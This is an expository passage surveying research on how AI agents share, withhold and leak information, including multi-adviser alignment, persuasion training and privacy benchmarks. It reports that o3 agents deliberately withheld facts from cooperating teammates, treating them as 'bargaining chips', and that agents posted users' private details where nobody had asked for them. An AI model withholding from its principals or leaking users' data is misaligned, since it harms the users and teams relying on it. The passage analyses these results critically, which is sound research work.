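All of this requires agents to be much more transparent than they are today. Each agent must be able to check that the code it reads is the code that will run, and that the private information it receives is true. It must also be able to reveal its decision rule without revealing the private information stored with it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the two in separate modules. They also suggest placing copies of the agents in a secure box, where they can inspect one another and report only what the devices decide. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else.

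Neural networks make the problem harder because a commitment may be spread across millions of parameters that another agent can't interpret. Agents from different developers might need a shared format to read each other's commitment devices. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor current AI systems have the required abilities, and present their result as an ideal to work towards.

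### Several advisers and one user

One biased adviser gives a user limited information, but several advisers with different biases may reveal more. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who consults k AI systems before choosing an action. Each system's payoff also depends on that action, and its developer decides in advance how it will converse.

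Their condition, *approximate market alignment*, concerns the AIs as a group. Let u(a, θ) be the user's payoff from action a in state θ, and U<sub>i</sub>(a, θ) the payoff of AI i, both on a scale from 0 to 1. There must be non-negative weights w<sub>i</sub> that add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

|Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub>U<sub>i</sub>(a, θ) + c − u(a, θ)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. In other words, some weighted average of the AIs' goals must almost match the user's goals, even if no single AI's goals do. The user doesn't need to know the weights.

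The main example is a doctor choosing among drugs to benefit a patient. Suppose there are five drugs, and each manufacturer sponsors an AI whose goal is the patient's benefit plus 0.2 if the doctor prescribes that manufacturer's drug. Exactly one AI gets the bonus whichever drug the doctor prescribes, so the average of the AIs' goals is the doctor's goal plus a constant 0.04, and the condition holds with ε = 0. If the fifth manufacturer has no AI, the simple average of the other four AIs' goals favours their drugs by 0.05, and the condition holds with ε = 0.025.

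Under further conditions, the user's payoff in every equilibrium is within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned AI could have given her. To see why, suppose ε = 0 and her payoff in some equilibrium were lower than that. Any of the AIs could switch to advising her as an aligned one would, and she would make the same choices whichever AI switched. The weighted average of the AIs' gains from switching equals her own gain, so at least one AI would gain by switching, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

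This argument works only if her choices do not depend on which AI switches. This condition holds if an aligned AI could tell her exactly which action is best. It also holds if she evaluates the AIs beforehand and then uses only the best one, regardless of how much an aligned AI could tell her.

The AIs must also take account of each other. Collina and colleagues show why with an example in which a prosecutor and a defence lawyer advise a judge. The defendant is guilty with probability ⅔, and the two advisers' payoffs add up to the judge's. If each adviser ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer, as in the earlier persuasion example, gives the same advice for half of the guilty defendants as for the innocent ones, so that the judge acquits them all. The judge then reaches the right verdict two times in three, the same as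 with no advice. But a prosecutor who knows what the defence is doing gains by revealing the truth, because twice as many guilty defendants are then convicted. In equilibrium, the judge always reaches the right verdict.

The condition is easier to meet with more AIs, though it may take many. Suppose each AI's goals equal the user's plus independent random errors that average to zero. With ten actions and ten states, Collina and colleagues' formula guarantees an ε of 0.05 with 95% probability once there are 1,659 AIs. Fewer may be enough, since this is a worst-case calculation. The assumption that the errors are independent is a bigger problem. If developers train their models on similar data, or all want users to stay online longer, the models share a bias that no weighted average can remove.

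Collina and colleagues tested the condition by having a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios under 100 variations of a prompt, then comparing these ratings with the model's ratings under the original prompt. The best weighted average of the variations had about 52% less squared error than the best single variation. When the target was real people's film ratings, the reduction was about 71%, though a simple average did worse than the best single variation. A weighted combination of nine language models also came closer to people's survey answers than any single model did. These results support the idea that combining models helps, but the experiments measured average error, while the condition limits the error for every action and state.

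They also calculated equilibria for small games with up to six AIs, in which the user picks one as an adviser. The user always did at least as well as the theory guarantees, and adding a second AI usually helped a lot. Each AI in these games was a table of payoffs, and a computer worked out its best strategy, so the results don't show that deployed models would compete this way.

The guarantee also assumes that the user knows how each AI converses and that she draws the right conclusions from what it tells her. Collina and colleagues justify commitment on the grounds that a deployed model's weights are fixed and expensive to change. They expect cheap talk to describe AI agents better as the agents keep more memory and adapt over time.

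Even without commitment, a user can sometimes get the truth by comparing reports. Suppose two agents know how much of the server a job needs, and both want 0.1 more than that. If the scheduler grants nothing whenever their reports differ, neither agent gains by exaggerating alone. Wolitzky describes a general version of this threat and warns that its assumptions may be unrealistic. The threat works only if both agents know the same facts and dislike the same response, and it fails if they can agree on a lie beforehand.

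## What language-model agents share and withhold

In the theory so far, an agent reveals a fact if it gains by doing so and withholds it otherwise. Language-model agents often do the opposite. In experiments, they have withheld facts from partners who shared their goal and posted their users' private details where nobody had asked for them.

### Help that costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of one model in a simulated company for 20 rounds. The company has 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, split among the agents at the start. Each agent always has two tasks. A task requires four particular pieces and earns the agent $10,000 when it submits them. A public directory lists which agents hold each piece. Agents can request and send as many pieces as they like for free, and a sender keeps its own copy. Every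 agent's prompt includes instructions to cooperate and to maximise the whole group's revenue.

The best plan is to ask for every missing piece, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A simple program that did this completed 204 tasks on average. Of the eight models, Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest with 161, while OpenAI's o3 completed 34. A model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, did not predict its result, though eight models are too few to rule out a link.

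To separate inability from unwillingness, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software truthfully answered every request, so agents only had to ask and submit. In another, software sent the requests, so agents had to answer them and submit. The table shows the share of the 204 tasks that agents completed.

| Model | Normal game | Software answers requests | Software makes requests |
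|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 89.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 80.3% | 90.7% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 92.1% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 75.5% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6% | 95.3% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 25.6% | 86.4% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 94.9% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8% | 14.4% | 30.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered other agents but was bad at asking for the information it needed. With o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini, problems arose when the agents had to answer, and Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models withheld information.

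The agents' private notes support this for o3. About 39% of its notes contained phrases about withholding, leverage or putting its own tasks first, and in one o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". All the agents had the same goal, so they had nothing to bargain over.

The evidence that o3-mini withheld on purpose is much weaker. Only 0.1% of its notes contained such phrases, and it answered 95% of requests in the normal game. It also completed far fewer tasks when software made the requests (35) than when it made them itself (103), whereas an agent that withheld on purpose would have done so in both versions. The software asked every holder for every missing piece, so the agents may have lost track of the messages. They submitted only 61% of the tasks for which they had all the pieces, and answered 77% of requests in that version. If each of four pieces arrives with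 a probability of 77%, all four arrive only about a third of the time.

Yadav and colleagues then tried three remedies. Spelling out the best plan in the prompt raised GPT-5 mini's total from 79 tasks to 157 and o3's from 34 to 63. Paying the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared raised o3's total to 100 and GPT-5 mini's to 137. The third remedy hid the other agents' earnings, the public system messages and the agent's own earlier notes. It helped o3-mini and GPT-4.1 mini, but because it hid all three at once, the result can't show whether rivalry over earnings caused the problem.

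On their account, clear instructions help models that struggle to do the task, and payments help models that withhold. GPT-5 mini doesn't fit this account, because it did nearly everything right when software answered the requests, yet gained more from the instructions than from the payment. It may have taken the order to cooperate as permission to trade favours until it was instructed to send what others asked for. With the payment, even a selfish agent had a reason to share every piece, but the o3 group still completed only half of the possible tasks, so indifference about helping can't be the whole explanation.

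### Private facts in public posts

In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) simulated a discussion site modelled on Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for AI agents. For 25 simulated days, 2,533 agents running on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano posted, replied and voted in 124 communities. Each agent had an invented profile of the person it served, with about 97 facts on subjects such as health, money and work.

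About 2,500 of the 111,209 posts and replies, or roughly 2%, revealed something private. The rate was below 2% in communities about memory and agent tools, and above 16% in the community for introductions.

A reply leaked 12.8% of the time if the reply before it had leaked, and 1.6% of the time if it hadn't. That is an eightfold difference, though the paper's introduction gives it as 5.1. Priyanshu and colleagues attribute the difference to peer influence, but the topic of the thread could explain much of it. For example, if 5% of replies were in communities where 16% of replies leak, the rest were in communities where 1% leak, and no agent influenced any other, a reply would still leak 7.9% of the time after a leak and 1.6% after a clean reply. Comparing replies within each community would show how much of the difference comes from agents copying one another.

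Rates were much higher in a second test, in which each agent acted alone in a frozen copy of the site for between 10 and 50 actions. Some versions of the site contained popular planted posts in which fictitious agents casually revealed facts about their users. For OpenAI models, Priyanshu and colleagues report a violation rate of 45.30% in their multi-turn setting, compared with 19.95% on CIMemories, an existing test in which a model responds only once.

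The two tests also set different tasks, so the gap between their results can't measure the effect of the presence of others alone. The model that judged the posts was given each post and the user's profile, but not the community or the surrounding conversation. The study defines privacy by whether a disclosure is appropriate to its setting, and the model's judgments couldn't take that setting into account. Priyanshu and colleagues therefore treat their counts as an upper bound.

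Half of the runs included an instruction not to reveal private information. This instruction reduced the number of posts that leaked private information by 79% for GPT-5, but by only 24% for GPT-5 mini and 20% for GPT-4o.

### Facts that travel too far

An agent can share information with another agent that is allowed to have it, and that agent can then pass it to someone who isn't. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) tested whether such leaks depend on which agents can communicate with each other. They ran 485 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work under six communication arrangements, mostly with agents running on the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. Each scenario had a protected fact and rules about who could receive it. The table gives the results when no agent was trying to extract information.

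| Arrangement | Number of agents | Scenarios in which an added agent received the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator and one worker | 2 | 0% |
| Coordinator and six workers | 7 | 35.3% |
| Everyone can message everyone | 4 | 45.6% |
| Everyone can message everyone | 7 | 44.1% |
| Everyone can message everyone | 10 | 44.7% |
| Two-level hierarchy | 7 | 49.9% |

The highest rate, with attackers included, was 52.2%. The paper's 0% baseline comes from the two-agent arrangement, which had no added agents to receive anything, so it is fairer to compare the three seven-agent arrangements, where the rate ranged from 35.3% to 49.9%. When every agent could message every other, the rate was almost the same with ten agents as with four.

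These rates are far above the one in six at which private recommendations lost their advantage in the two-firm example, although agents may be less likely to pass on an investment tip than a client's details.

The share of scenarios with any unauthorised disclosure stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, so the arrangement affected who received leaked facts more than whether they leaked. The absolute levels are harder to trust, because Ogundoyin and Ikram also report that the fact reached an unauthorised recipient in 84% to 86% of scenarios. By their definitions, that figure should not exceed the share with any unauthorised disclosure.

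The choice of *framework*, the software that connects the agents and passes their messages, also changed the leakage rate by a factor of about 150. Leakage depended on what agents said to each other as well. In longer scripted conversations, agents revealed the protected fact in 26% of the turns that asked them to confirm something, but in less than 3% of turns of any other kind.

### The right colleague and the right channel

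*SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores sharing and privacy together, because an agent that says nothing would pass a test that counts only leaks. Its 160 workplace scenarios each involve three to five agents, which can post to the whole group or send private messages. Each agent's instructions specify which facts it may share with everyone, which it may share only in private, and which it must keep secret. In one scenario, a human-resources agent must help a manager and a finance agent plan layoffs without revealing that a particular employee is on protected leave.

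The scores in the table come from a basic prompt, except those in the last column. The overall score is the geometric mean of four measures: the three shown and how quickly agents obtain what they need. A very low score on any one measure therefore lowers the overall score.

| Model | Shared what it should | Asked for what it needed | Privacy violations | Overall | Overall with best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
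| GPT-5 | 75.1% | 21.6% | 8.1% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 nano | 63.5% | 18.3% | 10.6% | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.3% | 21.1% | 24.3% | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.3% | 15.9% | 1.5% | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.2% | 13.4% | 3.5% | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 43.8% | 15.3% | 9.2% | 0.15 | 0.40 |

Every model did worst at asking colleagues for information. In about 80% of the failures, the agent never asked for the fact. In the rest, it asked the wrong colleague or used the wrong channel. The instructions listed what each agent could share, but agents had to work out for themselves what to ask. However, the score counts only deliberate questions, so an agent gets no credit for a fact that a colleague volunteers. GPT-5 scored 0.98 out of 1 for speed, so it may often not have needed to ask.

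YS and colleagues also tried prompts that make an agent consider what the others know. In one method, a second call to the same model before each turn describes what every other agent seems to know and want, and warns of privacy risks. This reduced GPT-4o's violations from 9.2% to 1.9% and raised the share of facts it passed on correctly from 43.8% to 52.3%. Llama 4 Maverick also improved on both measures, so these agents didn't have to say less to improve privacy.

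The results varied by model. The same method reduced GPT-5's violation rate only from 8.1% to 5.5%. A simpler privacy checklist more than halved GPT-5's violation rate but raised DeepSeek-R1's from 1.5% to 5.1%.

GPT-4o did best when it kept running notes about the other agents. To check whether the content of the notes mattered, YS and colleagues had it keep notes of the same length about its own plans instead. Its overall score was 0.40 with notes about others, 0.33 with notes about its own plans, and 0.15 with the basic prompt. So about 70% of the improvement over the basic prompt came from keeping organised notes, whoever they were about.

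### Reasoning that spreads mistakes

Agents that work on the same problem often show each other their full reasoning. If one of them makes a persuasive mistake, the others may adopt it, and their agreement is then weak evidence that the answer is right. *DarkForest* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) keeps three agents apart until each has answered, then passes only a short summary of the answers to a coordinator.

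The summary weights each answer by the agents' record on practice questions. Ignoring corrections for badly formatted output and for related models, an answer z scores

s(z) = R × Σ<sub>i</sub> α<sub>i</sub>(0.5 + c<sub>i</sub>),

where the sum covers the agents that gave the answer. Here α<sub>i</sub> is how often agent i has been right, c<sub>i</sub> is its stated confidence from 0 to 1, and R is how often this particular group of agents has been right when only they agreed.

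Suppose two agents with records of 0.6 and 0.5 answer 12, and a third with a record of 0.8 answers 15. All three state a confidence of 0.5. When the first two have agreed with each other and the third has disagreed, they have been right 40% of the time. The third has been right 75% of the time when no other agent gave its answer. The answer 12 scores 0.4 × (0.6 + 0.5) = 0.44 and 15 scores 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, so 15 ranks higher in the summary, although a majority vote would choose 12.

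Li and colleagues compared DarkForest with seven other methods, using models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. In the debates, agents read each other's reasoning and revised their answers. The majority vote used the same three independent answers as DarkForest.

| Test | Questions | Debate | Majority vote | DarkForest | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
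| MATH (mathematics) | 500 | 57.4 | 71.8 | 76.8 | 71.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 50 | 64.0 | 68.0 | 84.0 | 86.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 2,100 | 55.9 | 53.0 | 58.4 | 55.9 |
| GPQA (science) | 198 | 35.9 | 40.4 | 39.9 | 40.4 |
| FinQA (finance), final answer | 300 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 15.7 | 16.0 |
| FinQA, calculation steps | 300 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 11.3 | 8.7 |
| LegalBench (law) | 500 | 57.6 | 65.0 | 68.0 | 69.0 |

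The paper's headline gain of "up to 30.7%" is a relative increase on FinQA's calculation steps, from 26 correct answers out of 300 (8.7%) to 34 (11.3%). The gains on MATH and MMLU-Pro are based on more questions. Of the other four measures, DarkForest was one question behind the best method on HumanEval and within one percentage point of it on the rest. It also used far less text than most methods in which agents exchange reasoning.

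DarkForest learnt its weights from 50 to 114 practice questions per test, which gave it an advantage that didn't come from saying less. On MATH, removing the coordinator and choosing the highest-scoring answer gave the same accuracy, so the whole gain there came from weighting the answers well.

Comparing debate with a majority vote is a cleaner test of whether sharing reasoning helps. The majority vote beat debate on six of the seven measures, though debate won on MMLU-Pro, which has the most questions. These results support keeping first answers independent, at least for small models. They don't show that agents should withhold evidence their partners lack, because every agent started with the same question.

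### What instructions and training can change

An operator can rewrite a prompt in minutes, but the same instruction may greatly change one model's behavior and barely affect another's. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares prompting with training in cases where an opponent probes an agent for facts to use against the agent's user. For example, a landlord might ask a tenant's agent how soon the tenant has to move.

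Leakage here means how much an opponent that has never seen the user's records can infer from a reply. Each private fact has a weight of 1, 2 or 3, depending on how much harm disclosing it could do. If an agent has three facts with those weights and fully reveals only the most harmful one, its leakage is 3/6, or 50%. The table shows average leakage with a basic prompt, with a prompt that tells the agent to reason about loyalty, and after training.

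| Model | Basic prompt | Loyalty prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% | 54.2% | 19.0% |
| Marin 8B | 56.6% | 56.5% | 13.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.0% | 19.3% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3% | 16.3% | Not trained |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.3% | 12.5% | Not trained |

In training, the model writes several replies to the same message. A fixed opponent model lists the private facts it can infer from each reply, and a judge compares that list with the user's records. Each reply's reward is U − 0.5L, where U is its progress on the user's task and L is its leakage, both from 0 to 1. The model becomes more likely to write replies that score above the group's average. The reward can favour a reply that leaks some facts if it makes enough extra progress on the task. A reply that completes the task but leaks half the facts scores 0.75, while one that leaks nothing but makes two-thirds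 of the progress scores 0.67.

Average task progress rose by 5 to 11 percentage points after training, so the agents did not protect their users just by refusing to talk. False or misleading statements appeared in at most 3.1% of replies, at similar rates before and after training. The two models tested against Claude Haiku 4.5, an opponent not used in training, kept 82% to 87% of their reduction in leakage. Leakage was 22.6 points higher when training checked replies directly against the list of secrets instead of using the opponent's inferences, so those inferences seem to have exposed hints that the direct check missed.

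Huang and colleagues measured leakage one reply at a time, and their opponent did not learn during training. A patient opponent could gather more over a long negotiation. Huang and colleagues also sorted the facts in advance into those the task required the agent to share and those an opponent could exploit, but real facts are often both. In the trade experiments, agents that learnt which resource the other side preferred usually found better swaps, and an agent trained to hide such preferences might miss those swaps. It is not known whether a loyal agent would still answer its colleagues' requests in Yadav and colleagues' game.

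An operator can also leave the model unchanged and filter its messages. Ogundoyin and Ikram built a filter that looks for protected facts in each message and alters them if the recipient isn't allowed to have them. It reduced unauthorised disclosure from 96.7% to 29.3% and preserved 94.1% of permitted disclosures. Removing every detected fact regardless of recipient reduced unauthorised disclosure to 28.3% but preserved only 20.5% of permitted disclosures. The filter needs a reliable list of who may know what. Even with one, it can fail to recognise a protected fact, and such failures accounted for 95.5% of the unauthorised disclosures that got through.

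## Training a system to decide what to disclose

Someone has to write the list of who may know what before a filter can enforce it. In a small game, an informer can work out what to tell each agent by solving a linear programme. In a long interaction, it would need a signal for every situation that could arise, and it may not know the payoffs or how one round leads to the next. It can instead use *reinforcement learning*, trying signals, recording the results, and gradually favouring those that lead to higher payoffs.

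Lin and colleagues name two difficulties in training a sender. First, its signals affect what the receiver does and therefore which situations arise later, so the sender's training data shifts whenever its policy changes. Second, the receiver can ignore the signals. Early in training they are almost random, so a receiver that is also learning soon disregards them. The sender then gets the same reward whatever it sends and can't learn which signals work better.

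### The Markov signalling game

Lin and colleagues model disclosure as a *Markov signalling game*. At each step, the sender sees the full state s, while the receiver sees only part of it, o. The sender sends a signal σ, and the receiver takes an action a. The action and the state determine both sides' rewards and the probability of each possible next state. Signals affect rewards only by changing what the receiver does. Each side tries to maximise its own total reward over the game.

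Write φ(σ | s, o) for the sender's policy and π(a | o, σ) for the receiver's. The usual way to improve φ is a *policy gradient*, an estimate of how the sender's total reward would change if it adjusted φ slightly. It is the average of

Q(s, σ) ∇ log φ(σ | s, o),

where Q is the total reward the sender can expect after sending σ in state s, and ∇ means the rate of change as the sender adjusts its policy. Lin and colleagues object that the receiver's action doesn't appear in this formula, and call the estimate biased. Their *signalling gradient* is the average of

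W(s, a) [∇ log φ(σ | s, o) + ∇ log π(a | o, σ)],

where W is the total reward the sender can expect once the receiver has taken action a. The added term measures how adjusting the signal would change the probability of that action. The sender needs access to the receiver's network during training to calculate it.

The claim that the usual formula is biased is doubtful if the receiver's policy is fixed. Suppose the receiver accepts an offer 80% of the time after signal 1 and 20% of the time after signal 0, and the sender earns 1 per acceptance. Sending signal 1 one percentage point more often raises the sender's expected reward by 0.006. The usual formula gives exactly this result because its Q values, 0.8 for signal 1 and 0.2 for signal 0, already average over the receiver's responses. The added term estimates the same effect in a different way, so including it roughly doubles the estimate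 without changing its direction. The term may still help, since tracing a signal through the receiver's network is often less noisy than learning from trial and error alone.

Both formulas leave out how the receiver will change its own policy in response. Lin and colleagues describe an additional term that would account for this but leave studying its effect to future work.

### Keeping the signals worth following

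A static obedience constraint treats each signal as a recommended action. Lin and colleagues think this is too unforgiving for a sender that learns by making mistakes, so they allow more signals than actions and let the receiver respond to each signal with a mixture of actions. For every pair of signals σ and σ′, their *extended obedience constraint* is

Σ<sub>s</sub> d(s) φ(σ | s, o) Σ<sub>a</sub> [π(a | o, σ) − π(a | o, σ′)] W<sub>R</sub>(s, a) ≥ 0,

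where d(s) is how often state s comes up and W<sub>R</sub> is the receiver's expected total reward. When the sender sends σ, the receiver must do at least as well by responding to σ as it would by acting as if it had received σ′. In training, the sender maximises its own reward minus a penalty, which is a fixed weight λ times the amount by which its policy violates these constraints.

The first test is a standard persuasion problem. A professor writes letters for students, a third of whom are strong, and a company's hiring department decides whom to hire. The department gains 1 from a strong hire and loses 1 from a weak one, while the professor gains 1 from any hire. Suppose the professor recommends every strong student and a share y of the weak ones, and the department hires everyone he recommends. He then gains ⅓ + ⅔y, and the left-hand side of the constraint is (1 − 2y)/3, which turns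 negative when y passes ½. Beyond that point, raising y by 0.01 increases his gain by about 0.0067 and the penalty by about 0.0067λ. If λ is below 1, he keeps recommending more weak students until the department stops hiring.

In this calculation, any λ above 1 leaves y at ½. In the experiments, the professor became more honest as λ rose, until λ reached about 3.75.

Lin and colleagues trained the professor and the department together, running each method from at least 15 random starting points. The table gives the outcome each method reached and its value per student. DIAL, an older method for fully cooperative agents, trains the sender on the receiver's feedback.

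| Training method | Outcome | Professor | Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either gradient, no constraints | Nobody is hired | 0 | 0 |
| DIAL | Honest letters | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Either gradient, with constraints | Letters for all strong and almost half of weak students | Just under 0.67 | Just above 0 |

The result here depended on the constraints, not on the choice of gradient. But the constraints ensure only that the department does no worse than it would by ignoring the letters. The combined payoff is 0.67 whether the letters are honest or come from the trained professor, because a weak hire raises the professor's payoff by as much as it lowers the department's.

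The signal the professor used for a strong student also varied between runs, and was 1 in some and 0 in others. The department trained alongside him always learnt his code, but one that had learnt the opposite code would hire only the weak students he hadn't recommended, and lose about 0.33 per student. This counts against Lin and colleagues' expectation that a trained sender will persuade any rational receiver.

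The second test, *Reaching Goals*, involves a sequence of linked decisions. A receiver that sees only its own position searches a small grid for a green apple. The sender sees everything but earns a reward only when the receiver reaches a red apple. Lin and colleagues report that the signalling gradient was essential in this game. The sender earned less when the receiver could also see the green apple, just as a firm with its own test was harder to influence.

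*Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026) gives a formula for how often a sender must serve a receiver's interests, based on how well the receiver could do alone. Suppose a receiver earns 6 over a whole game by relying on its own observations, 10 when the sender serves the receiver's interests, and 2 when the sender serves its own. The sender must then serve the receiver's interests at least (6 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 50% of the time. If the receiver could earn 8 alone, the minimum would be 75%.

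### A new receiver in every round

A receiver that expects to meet the sender again may turn down good advice now to get more honest advice later. For instance, the hiring department could hire nobody until the letters became more honest. Lin and colleagues cite a proof by Jiarui Gan and colleagues that finding the sender's best policy against such a far-sighted receiver is NP-hard.

One way around this is to assume that a long-lived sender meets a new receiver in every round, and each receiver cares only about its own round. *Sequential Information Design* (2022) calls this a *Markov persuasion process*. A platform that advises each customer once roughly fits this model. Because only the sender looks ahead, the receiver's obedience constraint is the same as in a one-off game.

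In the single-agent investment example, the sender did best to recommend investing in half of the bad states. If it earns 1 per investment, but each investment in a bad state reduces its later earnings by more than 1, perhaps by deterring future investors, it does better to recommend investing only in good states. The sender is then limited by these later losses rather than by obedience, since an investor would still have followed the extra recommendations.

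Early work on this model assumed that the sender knew the receivers' rewards. *Markov Persuasion Processes* (Stradi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) removes that assumption and gives an algorithm for a sender that starts with no knowledge of the environment and gets only partial feedback.

### Several senders, several receivers

*Multi-Sender Persuasion* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies senders that all know the state and signal to one receiver at the same time, such as two ride-hailing apps competing for a driver. It proves that finding one sender's best reply is NP-hard even with two senders, because the other sender's signals leave the receiver with many possible beliefs and a single policy has to work for all of them.

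One equilibrium is easy to find. If the receiver has a single best action in each state and the senders have enough signals, they can all reveal that action, and no sender can change what the receiver does by hiding it alone. The senders may prefer other equilibria, so Hossain and colleagues train neural networks to predict each sender's payoff and use the predictions to search for one of those. The networks have to handle sudden jumps in payoff, because a tiny change in a signal can change the receiver's action.

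The search is for a *local equilibrium*, in which no sender gains by making a small change to its policy. Hossain and colleagues checked this by sampling changes of up to 0.005 in each signal probability, so a larger change might still benefit a sender. In randomly generated problems, the equilibria they found left the senders much better off than full revelation did. The receiver cannot have gained, because full revelation is already its best outcome.

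In one application, Hossain and colleagues test their network on seven firms advertising to a customer who buys at most one product. A firm earns 1 if the customer buys from it. The firms' total payoff, which the researchers call social welfare, was 0.699 with this network and 0.498 with a standard one. This total is the probability that the customer buys something, and it doesn't measure whether the product was good.

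With several receivers, the sender has to decide how to combine their signals. Lin and colleagues define this version of their game but don't test it. They note that the set of possible combinations is very large and that choosing each receiver's signal separately reduces the problem to the one-receiver case. But in the example of the two investing firms, drawing the signals separately led to less investment than the best joint policy. *Multi-Receiver Online Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) also identifies correlating the disclosures as the new challenge.

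When receivers' actions are complements, meaning that each receiver gains more from an action if others also take it, a trained sender can satisfy every ordinary obedience constraint and still fail, because the receivers may settle on the worse equilibrium. *Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* (2026) therefore uses sequential obedience constraints, which are stricter.

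Another approach is to train a mediator that acts for any agent that delegates to it. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests this in a two-step prisoner's dilemma, where each agent gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Without a mediator, the agents cooperated less than 0.1% of the time in the first step. In one version with a mediator, both delegated more than 99% of the time, and the mediator nearly always cooperated if both had delegated and rarely did if only one had. In another version, one agent delegated only about 1% of the time. Like a receiver deciding whether to obey, an agent needs a reason to delegate.

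### A governor for language-model agents

A language model can write its signals in ordinary prose. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) applies Lin and colleagues' extended constraints to messages such as reference letters, which suggest a range of responses rather than a single action. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning made even small models significantly more persuasive.

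In *Instigating Cooperation among LLM Agents using Adaptive Information Modulation*, Chen, Ilami and colleagues (2024) trained a small neural network, the *governor*, to choose which true facts about past behaviour each language-model agent sees. The governor writes no text itself. They placed 20 agents running on Llama 3 70B in a random network where each pair had a 25% chance of being linked. For 20 steps, each agent played a prisoner's dilemma with every neighbour and could treat each one differently. Each player got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0.

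Before training the governor, Chen and colleagues showed an agent different histories, each 100 times. The table gives the percentage of times it cooperated. "Rarely" means less than 33% of the time and "often" means more than 66%. In the last three columns, the agent also read that it had itself cooperated "sometimes".

| Last moves | Saw last moves only | Neighbours rarely cooperate | Neighbours sometimes cooperate | Neighbours often cooperate |
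|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Agent cooperated, partner defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent defected, partner cooperated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Both defected | 49 | 0 | 29 | 98 |

The agents in the second column repeated actions that had earned a high reward, and they cooperated about half the time after mutual defection. Chen and colleagues compare this behaviour to tit-for-tat, but a tit-for-tat agent would cooperate after its partner had cooperated. News about the neighbours had the most effect after mutual defection, when it could restart cooperation or prevent it. Bad news also ended cooperation between partners who had just cooperated.

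The governor's reward was the sum of all the agents' scores. After the first step, the governor showed each agent the last moves. It could also show the long-run records of either the agent and its partner or the agent and its neighbours. Chen and colleagues compared the governor with three fixed policies, each of which always showed one kind of history. Each score is the total for both players in a game, so the maximum is 6.

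| Policy | Average cooperation | Cooperation in last step | Average score per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained governor | 88% | 100% | 5.59 |
| Always show neighbours' record | 76% | 88% | 5.16 |
| Last moves only | 62% | 80% | 4.64 |
| Always show partner's record | 11% | 4% | 2.51 |

Compared with the best fixed policy, the governor raised cooperation by 12 percentage points and scores by about 8%. Choosing the wrong fixed policy made a much larger difference. Chen and colleagues think that seeing a partner's full record makes agents less forgiving. About half of all first moves in these games were defections, so most agents soon had a partner who had defected.

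Their main results give the cooperation the governor achieved but not which histories it chose. The agents' responses suggest it should have learnt to show the neighbours' record when the neighbours often cooperate and hide it when they rarely do. An operator could write that rule by hand, and comparing it with the trained governor would show how much the training added. A simple rule can be enough in other settings. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) simulates a workflow with too few human reviewers and finds that an easily understood priority rule, derived from the best adaptive policy, keeps almost all of that policy's advantage.

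Each policy was run only ten times, and the agents behaved differently in play than in the preliminary test. If they had followed the second column exactly after a random first move, cooperation would have averaged about 80% instead of 62%, and reached 97% instead of 80% by the last step. Wording also had large effects. Adding a sentence telling agents to act as if they were taking part raised first-step cooperation from zero to about 50%. When the prompt gave cooperation records as numbers, agents based their choices entirely on a threshold such as 70%, so Chen and colleagues switched to words.

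### Receivers that learn or differ from expectations

The rule for hiding the neighbours' record works only on agents that don't wonder why it is missing. An agent that knew the rule would take a missing record as a sign that the neighbours rarely cooperate, just as buyers assume the worst when a seller withholds information, and it would defect. The agents in the experiment ran on a fixed model and couldn't carry lessons from one run to the next, but agents that keep learning might work out why the governor hides a record.

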